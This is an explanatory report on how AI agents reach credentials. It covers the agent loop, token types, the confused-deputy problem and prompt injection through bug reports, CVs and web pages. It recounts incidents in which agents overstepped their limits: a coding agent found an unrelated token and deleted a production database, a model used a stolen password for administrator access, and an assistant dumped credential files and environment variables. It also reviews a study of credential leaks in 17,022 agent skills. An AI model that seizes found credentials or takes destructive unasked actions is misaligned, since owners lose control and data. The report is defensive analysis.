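# How AI agents gain access to credentials and secrets

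## What it means for an agent to have access to a credential

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts: one or more models, a memory, a set of tools, and an outside environment such as a browser, a file system or a database. Much of the work people give agents requires a login. For example, an agent needs access to a company's code to fix bugs and to a mailbox to answer mail.

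A credential is data that proves to a system that a request is authorised, such as a password, API key, token or private key. Its secret value is the actual string of characters. An agent "having access" to a credential can mean several different things. The agent may have read the secret value, or may have seen only the credential's name. It may use a tool that somebody has already logged in to, or start an automated job that receives a token. It may also read a log in which software has masked part of the secret.

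### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The agent software assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The software, not the model, runs the command, then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. The text the model receives at each step is its context.

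In one of Bolin's examples, the model asks for the contents of a README file, and the next request includes the file's text. If the model read a configuration file containing a token, the token would be included the same way. It would also be sent again in later requests, because Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier tool outputs. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which in an early version was a summary that the model wrote. Bolin presents this replacement as a way to save room, so it can't be relied on to remove a secret.

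A secret in the context can spread to other places. One is the transcripts that developers keep. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts, from its own tests and training runs among other sources, for signs that an agent had reached the internet. Some agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next, and Kim and colleagues list leakage of private data among the risks of such memory. A model that writes code may put a token straight into a script that needs one, and the token then goes wherever the script goes. A model that can send mail or post comments may include the token in a message. None of this requires an attacker, because the model generates new text from the text in its context, which includes the token.

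An agent can also use a credential constantly without the model ever receiving it. Codex uses an Authorization header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request, to identify itself to the server that runs the model. The software sets that header according to a configuration file, while the server builds the prompt from the body of the request. The credential therefore stays out of the context unless a command the model requests prints it.

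### Kinds of credential

A password is a string that a person or program presents with an account name, and it usually gives them access to everything the account can do. An API key is a long random string that a service issues so that a program can make requests without a person typing anything.

Many API keys behave as bearer tokens. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard on the subject, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The holder doesn't have to give further proof of identity, so a copy in a transcript works as well as the original. Jones and Hardt advise against putting bearer tokens in web addresses, because servers are very likely to log the address and the token with it.

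OAuth is a procedure for issuing tokens so that users do not have to share their passwords. A program asks the user for approval and receives an authorisation grant. It exchanges the grant at an authorisation server for an access token, and presents the token to the server that holds the data.

A private key works differently because its owner never sends it anywhere. A program uses the key to compute a signature, and the other side checks the signature against the matching public key. Someone who listens in on the exchange does not learn the key, but an agent that reads the key file has all it needs to sign.

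The harm a leaked credential can do depends partly on its scope and its expiry. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. In OAuth, each authorisation server defines its own scope values and there is no central registry, so "write" at one service may cover far more than "write" at another. Its expiry is the time after which servers reject it. In a sample response from Jones and Hardt, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, but it comes with a refresh token that a program can exchange for a new access token. The one-hour lifetime limits a thief who copied only the access token, but it may do little to limit one who also copied the refresh token.

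Rotation means issuing a new credential and disabling the old one. It is the remedy for a leak, because deleting a transcript doesn't disable a token that someone has already copied from it. Rotation also breaks every program that still uses the old credential, which is one reason owners put it off.

### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

What an agent can do depends on more than the credentials it holds. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the things it can access, and authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not, but Alice can talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends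 partly on how the system has arranged its permissions and partly on how Alice behaves.

Secret values don't fit neatly into this scheme because, as Miller and Shapiro observe, access to plain data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". Anyone who can work out a number has it, and a private key is a number. An operating system can't take back a value that a program has already obtained. Once a secret value is in an agent's context, only the service it gives access to can still refuse a request, and that service can't distinguish a bearer token's owner from someone who copied the token.

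Two Unix commands, again from Miller and Shapiro, show how much authority a program can have without needing it. The command `cp` copies one file to another. It receives two file names as text and has to open the files itself, so it must run with the power to open any file the user could have named. The command `cat`, with its input and output redirected, can make the same copy, but the user's shell opens the two files first and hands over the open connections. `cat` needs only those two connections, but in practice it also runs with the user's full powers.

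Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. An agent that a developer starts in a terminal usually has ambient authority. It can reach the developer's files and saved logins because it runs under the developer's account, even though nobody gave it that access for the task.

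The classic account of how this goes wrong is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on how people used the programming language to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory.

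A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

The user never had permission to write to the file and never obtained a credential for it. He gave the compiler the file's name, and the compiler opened the file with its own authority. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the company, and had no way to indicate to the operating system which of them it was opening a file for.

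Simple fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write to all files in SYSX, since some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using. That would have stopped this user, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing records could not pass one on. The open connections that the shell gives to `cat` work on the same principle.

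### Prompt injection and mistaken initiative

Hardy's compiler had separate code for the statistics and for the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given the instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This form is indirect, because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. In the direct form, the attacker controls part of the input to the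 agent. David C describes language models as an "inherently confusable deputy". Database software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can call the agent's tools directly.

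An agent can misuse a credential without an attacker's involvement. It may meet an obstacle, find a password or token, and use it because doing so seems to serve the task. SecurityWeek reports a 2026 case in which one of Anthropic's models took a stored password from a third party's system, which it believed was part of its exercise, and used the password to gain administrator access. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Anthropic had written before releasing that model that it could become "overly agentic" and take risky actions without seeking permission. Screening the text that an agent reads may lower the risk of prompt injection, but it will not stop an agent from misusing a credential on its own initiative. Giving the credential a narrow scope limits the damage in both cases.

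### One token, five routes

Suppose a small company keeps its code in a repository on a hosting service. A bearer token lets whoever holds it read and change that repository and two others for 90 days. An agent helps with the programming and reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file. An outsider has filed one that contains instructions for the agent.

**(a) The agent reads the token.** The token is now in its context, so it can change the code through any program that makes web requests, even if the company gave it no tool for doing so. It can also change the other two repositories, which have nothing to do with its task. In the deletion at the software company PocketOS, the agent gained access this way, through a token in a file. If the agent follows the bug report, the outsider can have it alter the code and, if it has some channel to the internet, send out the token. He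 can then use the token from his own machine, without the agent, until the 90 days are up or the company rotates it.

**(b) The agent knows only the token's name.** It has seen a reference to `REPO_TOKEN` in a script, or a path in a vault, which is a program that stores secrets. The hosting service will not accept the name in place of the token. Miller and colleagues compare this to pointing to a door without holding its key. But if a program fills in the value whenever the agent runs a command that mentions the name, the agent can change the repository without ever seeing the token, and the outsider can steer it into doing so. If the agent can also run commands of its own choosing where the value has been filled in, one of them may print the token, and case (a) then applies.

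**(c) The agent has a tool that holds the token.** The agent sees only the tool's name, description and inputs. It can do what the tool offers, which a careful designer can make much less than the token permits. For example, a tool that can only propose changes to one repository, for a person to approve, leaves most of the token's scope out of reach. The outsider can cause any call that the tool accepts for as long as the agent keeps following his instructions, but he cannot take the token. This is the closest of the five to Hardy's compiler. The limits have to be in the tool itself. Codex restricts its own shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers enforce their own guardrails, including those that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data.

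**(d) The agent can start a job that receives the token.** Hosting services run automated jobs, known as CI jobs, in response to events such as a proposed code change, and may supply a job with secrets. The agent may know nothing about the token except that a job uses it. It has permission only to propose a change, but its authority may extend much further because the proposal is the job's input. If the job runs a fixed series of commands that the proposal cannot influence, the agent gains little authority beyond its permission. If the job executes code from the proposal while the token is within reach, whoever wrote that code can use the token and may be able to copy it. The outsider influences the job only indirectly, by steering the agent that writes the proposal, but the effect on the repository can be the same as in (a).

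**(e) The agent sees the token half masked in a log.** It learns that the token exists, which program used it and when, and perhaps the first and last few characters. It cannot change the repository, because the service rejects an incomplete token. The token's safety depends on how many characters are hidden, not on what fraction. A mask over 20 random characters, each drawn from the 62 letters and digits, leaves 62²⁰ possibilities, about 7 × 10³⁵, which is far too many to guess, while a mask over four leaves fewer than 15 million. The outsider can have the agent report the visible part, which may reveal who issued the token, or search other files, which the log may help locate, for a string that matches it.

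### The five questions

The same token thus gives the agent, and anyone who steers it, very different powers. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Does the secret value enter the model's context? If it does, copies may turn up anywhere that the agent's text goes.
2. Where does the credential work? Some tokens work from any machine on the internet, while others work only inside one platform or from one network. A server can also get this wrong: Jones and Hardt list among the known threats a token meant for one server that another accepts by mistake.
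3. What does it permit? The issuer sets the scope, and a tool may narrow it further. The useful comparison is with what the task requires.
4. How long does it last? The answer has to take in refresh tokens and the speed at which the owner can rotate. The effects may outlast the credential in any case, since a change to the code remains after the token that made it has expired.
5. Who can cause its use? This includes people who never see the credential and have no account on the system.

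An owner can mostly look up or test the answers to the first four questions. The fifth is harder because it concerns authority. Looking only at how a system's permissions are arranged gives what Miller and Shapiro call a conservative bound. If this analysis shows that someone can't cause a credential to be used, that result is reliable, but any other result means only that they might be able to. A more precise answer requires knowing how the programs in between behave. An analyst can read a compiler's source code, but nobody can yet predict which instructions in a bug report a language model will follow. So unless ordinary software stands between the report and the token, the company should count everyone who can file a bug report among those who can cause the token's use.

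## A token found in a file: the PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent used an API token it had found in a file on a developer's machine. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no attacker was controlling it. Agents can also expose secrets in files without searching for them. In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described an assistant that repeatedly read a whole file of credentials to get the one token it needed.

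### Nine seconds

Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long account that PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a cloud hosting platform.

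Partway through the task, the agent ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch, which he does not explain further. It responded by trying to delete a volume, Railway's term for a unit of disk storage. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that the company could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The agent sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the name of the delete operation and the ID of one volume. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the whole process took nine seconds.

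The next morning people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The token's value probably passed through the model's context, since an agent usually finds a token by printing the file that holds it. But a shell command can also copy a token from a file into a request without displaying it. Crane's post doesn't show which happened, because it includes the deletion request, with a placeholder for the token, but none of the earlier commands.

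### Why one token was enough

Railway's customers can manage their systems through a dashboard or an API, a web address to which programs send requests. According to Railway's *Public API*, the dashboard runs on the same API. The agent could already run shell commands and send web requests, so to use the API it needed only a token that Railway would accept.

Railway's own account came a few days later from its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The API treated the request just as it would have treated one from a deployment script, explains Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so the deletion ran. He lists four levels of access, which differ in how much of a customer's property they reach:

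| Level | What the token reaches | Railway's suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | A team's automated jobs |
| Project | One environment, such as staging or production, in one project | Deployments |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants when approving an application | Outside applications that act for a user |

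The token in the file was an account token, the broadest of the four. It was also long-lived, whereas Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. Anyone who copied the account token could have used it from any machine, on any of the company's projects, until it was revoked. Anyone who could read the file, or influence a program that could read it, could have caused the token to be used.

Railway accepted the request because the token's scope was broad, and the deletion took effect at once because it was made through the API. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, so the customer could still change their mind. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf confirms that this delay had existed for some time, but only for deletions made through the dashboard.

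People have run into this problem too. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reports using the same API operation on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, to remove one of two conflicting volumes. The customer picked the wrong one and lost a production database. In both cases, the request Railway received was the same as it would have been for a volume of test data.

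### How the data came back

On 25 April Crane wrote that the deletion had also erased the volume's backups, and that PocketOS had restored a copy three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Two days later he posted that Railway's chief executive had messaged him that the company had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab then wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data", and Railway confirmed the recovery by email to Live Science.

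Accounts that end with three months of lost bookings rely on Crane's first post. Railway's later statement is more reliable because Railway runs the storage and Crane himself passed on the news.

Abdelwahab also explains that the backups had seemed lost because the API request deleted their records along with the volume, so the dashboard showed them as unavailable. Railway keeps the backups that customers schedule, and it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has scheduled any. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway restored.

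Railway changed the API within days. It now delays volume deletions made through the API by 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, and Abdelwahab says it also delays deletion of the backups. He promised to review the screen where customers create tokens again. By August 2026, Railway was telling developers to choose the token with the least access their task required.

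Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and picks which workspaces and projects the agent's software can access. The tokens are short-lived and aren't stored on disk, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Those tools limit which requests an agent can make but don't stop it from making a permitted request at the wrong moment, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he concludes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. Crane was unhappy that Railway had promoted this server on 23 April, the day before his database was deleted.

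### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Railway and Cursor, but Railway more. He complains that Railway's API required no confirmation, that deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning each has a system administrator's powers. He writes that nothing on the token-creation screen warned him that a token for managing domains could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. He also points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in a mode that should have kept the agent from changing anything. At the end of April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

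Crane's claim about tokens is partly wrong, because Railway already had narrower tokens eight months before the deletion. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* lists three types of token and warns customers not to share the type that reaches all their resources. But Crane was right that an owner couldn't create a token for domain changes alone, because the types differ in which resources they reach, not in which actions they allow. In August 2026, the accepted answer in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway still had no read-only tokens.

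Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice was not obvious. He writes that the easiest way through the screen "produced a token with more access than the work required". Another customer's experience suggests how users come to choose broad tokens. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had used a workspace token that failed, and learned from a reply that the resources needed an account token. Until then jjao hadn't known that workspace tokens were a separate type. Someone who gets an error with a narrow token and then tries a broad one learns to start with the broad one next time.

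The other half of Railway's explanation concerns the agent. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. The agent may not account for the fact that a business depends on a volume. He also says that after a mistake, an agent tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. These generalisations are plausible, but Railway has an interest in them and Abdelwahab offers no measurements.

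Critics on social media blamed PocketOS for letting the agent access too much. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." A user in sungkhum's thread wrote that other customers should be fine as long as they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

Crane's reply is accurate about what he intended, but it explains little about what the agent could do. An agent that runs under a developer's account has ambient authority over the developer's files, so anyone who saves a token in one of them gives the agent access to it, knowingly or not. It is harder to fault Crane for not knowing the token's scope, because Railway's own engineer calls the screen unclear. Neither mistake would have done much harm without the other. The agent could at worst have broken some web addresses if the token had covered only domains, and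 it would have needed another token if the file had been out of reach.

### The agent's explanation

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply as a written confession. The model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked Railway's documentation, and had violated "every principle I was given". Many news reports led with these lines.

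The model generated this reply afterwards, from the conversation so far and a question that already implied fault. A reader with the full transcript could check parts of it, such as whether the agent had opened the documentation before acting. The word "guessed" is harder to check because it describes a reason. When someone asks a model for its reasons, it produces a plausible answer whether or not that answer matches the process that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that agents can be sycophantic, which would favour an apologetic answer to an angry user.

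Futurism warns that Crane's whole account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The warning also applies to his description of the agent searching for the token, which is the only direct account of how the agent found it. Railway could see that a request had arrived with a valid account token, but it presumably learned from Crane where the agent had found the token. Nobody has published the commands that would show whether the agent searched files for a token or came across one while reading for another purpose and then used it.

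### NordLayer's configuration file

NordLayer observed the case it reported through AI Scout, one of the security products it sells to businesses, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such leaks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* does not name the company involved, and no outsider appears to have confirmed the story, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to be credible.

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's written instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code. The token was in a configuration file, along with production passwords, a token for the company's internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the entire file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, the contents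 went to the outside company that ran the model.

The assistant next started work in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it listed all the computer's environment variables. These are named values that the operating system passes to programs when they start, and developers often put credentials in them. The list exposed more passwords and tokens. The assistant then reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and advised replacing them.

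In this case, secret values certainly entered the context, because NordLayer observed them in the text that the agent software sent to the model. TechRadar doesn't give the scope or expiry of any of them, and it reports no misuse. The assistant, anyone able to steer it, and anyone with access to a stored transcript of the ten sessions could have used them.

An experiment by Kevin Roleke, described on his own blog, suggests that the behaviour is common. He planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and used a small program to record every message that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code sent to the companies that run their models. He then asked the agents to look around the code and help set it up. Every agent sent at least one secret from each project, on every run. As Roleke recognises, this request practically invites an agent to open configuration files, so the result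 shows what happens in a setup task, not how often agents read secrets in general.

### Searching and over-reading

The two incidents involve different faults. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent lacked a credential for an action it had chosen, so it deliberately searched for one and used what it found. The harm came from that use. NordLayer's assistant had permission to use the GitLab token and was doing the task its user had set, but it read more than the task needed. The harm in that case was that copies of the other credentials ended up in places nobody had chosen.

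Over-reading happens because the simplest command for reading a file prints all of it. The assistant could have extracted only the line it needed, or had a script load the token without printing it, but both take more care, and the simple command works. A tool can cause a similar exposure when its output contains secrets the agent didn't request.

Listing the environment variables falls somewhere in between. Like the PocketOS agent, the assistant was looking for a credential, but it had instructions to use that credential, and it searched by printing all the variables. A search can therefore lead to over-reading, and the PocketOS agent may have read other secrets before it found the token without anyone noticing.

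An owner who monitors only for harmful actions would have caught the PocketOS deletion too late to prevent it, and would have missed all ten NordLayer sessions because the assistant did roughly what the engineer wanted. Monitoring outbound traffic would catch over-reading but might not reveal a search for credentials, since a request to Railway from a developer's computer looks like normal work.

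### Which measures would have changed the outcome

**Instructions to the agent.** Crane writes that both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules told the agent to avoid destructive actions, and he concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule the model quoted in its reply is narrower than he implies. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A broader rule might have prevented the deletion, but nobody could have relied on it. Even so, the accepted answer in the forum thread of August 2026 recommends instructing the agent to ask before it changes production. Crane doesn't mention whether he had set Cursor to require approval before it ran commands, which would have given a person the chance to block the request.

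At the company NordLayer observed, the instructions were part of the cause because they directed the assistant to a file full of other secrets. Instructions with a command that fetches only the GitLab token would probably have reduced the exposure, at least until the assistant was working in a copy of the project where the command failed.

**Narrower scope.** A project token for the staging environment would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because Railway would have refused a request concerning a production volume. A workspace token would not have helped if staging and production shared a workspace. A project token for production might not have helped either, and Crane would probably have needed that one, since a company's custom domains usually belong to the services its customers use. The job called for a token limited to domain changes, which Railway didn't offer. An owner may have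 been able to partly work around this by inviting a second user with a restricted role and creating the token from that account. When mariocodesforfun asked on the forum about read-only access, the reply was that tokens should inherit the access of the user who creates them.

In the NordLayer case, a narrower GitLab token would not have limited the other credentials in the file. Narrowing those would have made each leaked copy less useful but would not have prevented the leak. TechRadar also reports a second NordLayer case, in which an assistant's official connection to a company's documentation seemed to block certain pages. An employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and it did.

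If PocketOS had run the agent under a separate account, or in a container holding only the staging project, the agent would not have found this token. Such isolation works whatever the agent's reason for searching, and it doesn't require anyone to understand Railway's token types. But it works only if the owner knows where the credentials are, and Crane's token was in a file that nobody connected with the task.

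The NordLayer case was an accidental test of this measure. When the file was missing, the assistant turned to the environment variables and exposed more passwords. Removing one source of credentials can make matters worse if the agent can still reach another and its task still requires a credential. The assistant needed a way to use the GitLab token without opening a file that held other secrets. The token could have been kept in its own file, or a program could have filled in its value when a command ran.

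**Delayed deletion.** If Railway's 48-hour delay had already been in place, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion itself, probably the same afternoon, instead of waiting until Monday to hear that its data was safe. The agent would still have deleted the volume, and the rental companies would still have lost service for a while. Of the four measures, only this one would have helped PocketOS without anyone predicting what the agent would do or which token it would find.

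The 48-hour delay starts when a volume is deleted, but not when its contents are wiped, according to a forum reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. In November 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The delay also doesn't protect against commands run inside the database. docrocket-mad asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after one such command had destroyed a company's records. The accepted answer was that this differed from the PocketOS case, in which the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own API. An agent that finds a database password could do the same damage without using that API.

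A delay also cannot recover a secret that has already left the machine. The company that NordLayer observed could only rotate the credentials, as its assistant advised. These included credentials the assistant had read ten times and never needed.

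## Secrets printed into the agent's context: a study of 17,022 skills

NordLayer observed an assistant that exposed credentials by printing the file that held them. An agent can also receive a secret without opening such a file, if a program it runs for another purpose prints the secret along with its results. Researchers have studied this mainly in skills, which are add-ons for agents that anyone can write and publish.

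### How a script's output reaches the model

Under the open standard Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for one kind of task. The folder may also hold scripts. The agent software loads only the name and description at the start of a session. If a task matches the description, the agent reads the instructions and may then run the scripts. For example, a skill for a mail service might include a script that logs in and searches the mailbox.

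A script writes its results to standard output, the text channel that normally appears on the screen. Programmers use the same channel while they work. To check that a login succeeded, a programmer may add a line that prints the token the service sent back. This does little harm on the programmer's own machine. If the line is still there when the programmer publishes the skill, the token can reach a model in four steps:

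1. A user installs the skill and stores a token where the script can read it, usually in an environment variable or a configuration file.
2. The user asks for something that the skill can do, and the agent runs the script.
3. The script logs in with the token and does its work, then prints both the result and the token.
4. The agent software appends everything the script printed to the context, including the token.

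The agent can receive the token without looking for it or knowing that it exists. It was searching a mailbox, using a command that most users would have approved. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for skills in Claude, only a script's output enters the context when Claude runs it, not its code. The model therefore has no warning of what a script will print unless it opens the script first. A rule against the agent reading files of secrets would not help either, because the script reads the file.

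A token in the context may be easier to steal than one in an ordinary log file. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that an attacker needs file system access to read a log file, while any later prompt injection in the same conversation can reach a printed credential.

A skill's written instructions can have the same effect without a faulty script. The security company Snyk found popular, working skills for the personal AI assistant OpenClaw whose instructions have the agent pass API keys and passwords through its context. One skill has the agent save sensitive data as plain text in its memory or in configuration files.

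### Finding leaks in a marketplace

*Credential Leakage in LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem. It defines a leak as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose. Under this definition, a token printed into the context has already leaked, even if no one else sees it.

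The team took its sample from SkillsMP, a public marketplace that held 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026. They wanted to run the suspicious skills, but doing this for the whole marketplace would have taken too long, so they randomly selected 10%, or 17,022 skills. They searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of well-known types of API key, and dropped the 8,343 skills without a match.

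Most matches are harmless, since any skill that needs an API key will mention one. In the written instructions, the researchers kept a match only if nearby sentences suggested that the agent should handle or transmit the credential, or contained wording typical of prompt injection or deception. In the code, they kept a match if the program passed the credential to a function that sends data over the network, prints it or writes it to a file. This left 3,156 candidates.

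The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't harm anything outside it. They put mock credentials in the sandbox's environment variables and configuration files, and also passed them directly to the script when its documentation called for it. Each mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so the team could trace it if it turned up elsewhere. They recorded network traffic, files written to unexpected places and everything the programs printed.

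The researchers ran each skill three times in each of two conditions. In the benign condition, the agent received an ordinary request based on what the skill advertised. In the adversarial condition, the skill also had to process outside content, such as a web page, where they had placed an instruction to reveal the API key. They never directly told the agent to leak anything.

A skill advanced to the next stage if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three benign runs or at least one of the three adversarial runs. Chen and colleagues set the benign threshold higher to filter out chance results from a single run. They required only one adversarial run because they reasoned that one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness. In all, 1,427 skills advanced.

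Software could not reliably separate leaks from legitimate use, because a skill that sends a key to the service that issued it looks much like one that sends the key to a thief. Three authors therefore independently reviewed all 1,427 skills, comparing each skill's documentation with what the skill had done. They judged 907 to be benign and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the 17,022 skills studied. They attributed 437 of these to negligence and 83 to malice.

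| Behaviour in the sandbox | Skills | Benign | Negligent | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked under attack, and in at most one benign run | 237 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Leaked under attack and in at least two benign runs | 91 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| Leaked in at least two benign runs, never under attack | 1,099 | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 1,427 | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The reviewers' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. This is high, since kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Most disputes concerned the 1,099 skills in the third row, where the label depended on whether the documentation had declared the transmission. The other two groups were easier, and all 237 skills in the first row received the same label, which probably raised the average.

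### Negligent and malicious skills

The 437 negligent skills had 1,371 separate issues, which Chen and colleagues sort into four patterns. A skill can show more than one.

| Pattern | What happens | Issues | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information exposure | The skill prints or logs a secret, or returns it in a response | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | The developer wrote the secret into the published files | 249 | 107 |
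| Insecure storage | The skill passes the secret in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | The secret stays behind in a temporary file, cache or command history | 5 | 5 |

The study's best-known number, 73.5%, comes from the first row and is printing's share of the 1,371 negligent issues. Printing accounts for 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills. The category includes secrets in responses from other services as well as forgotten debugging lines.

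In one of the paper's examples, a skill for Google's office applications prints both the access token and the refresh token it receives at login, so the access token's expiry would offer little protection. Chen and colleagues don't report how much access the leaked credentials gave in general or how long they lasted.

A printed token usually belongs to the person who installed the skill, whereas a hardcoded one usually belongs to the developer and goes to everyone who downloads the skill. One web-scraping skill sent every request with the same session cookie, a token that keeps a user logged in to a website.

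In 72% of the cases of hardcoded secrets, the developers' notes on their changes show signs of an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants spread insecure habits. But they don't give the share for skills without hardcoded secrets, which could be just as high.

The 83 malicious skills account for the other 337 issues. The largest groups are code that gives an attacker control of the user's computer (176 issues) and encoding that hides commands from scanners (116). Of these skills, 37.3% combine several techniques. One skill advertised weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an outside server. The developer of such a skill intends to steal the secret, but the agent running it can leak the secret without intending to.

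### What "exploitable" means in the study

Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) leak credentials "during normal execution". If "normal" means without an attack, their own classification doesn't support that figure. Only 283 skills (54%) leaked in at least two of the three benign runs. The other 237 leaked under attack, and the paper describes them as behaving normally in normal scenarios. Some of these could have leaked in one benign run without meeting the two-run threshold, but at least 183 of them would have had to do so for the total to reach 466.

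The 89.6% appears to come from dividing the cases differently. The researchers found 54 skills with hardcoded credentials in their published files that showed no leak while running, which leaves 466. A skill therefore counts as exploitable if a credential leaked through at least one runtime channel, apparently in either condition. "Normal execution" seems to mean only that the skill was doing its usual work without special privileges, even if the web page it was reading contained an attack.

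This is the most plausible reading, but it does not explain everything. The reviewers received only skills that had shown a suspicious sign while running, so they should never have seen the 54 skills. Perhaps these skills used a hardcoded key to log in to a service they had declared, and the sandbox recorded the login but the reviewers excused it. The paper also reports that 481 skills become exploitable when they execute, 15 more than it says leaked at runtime.

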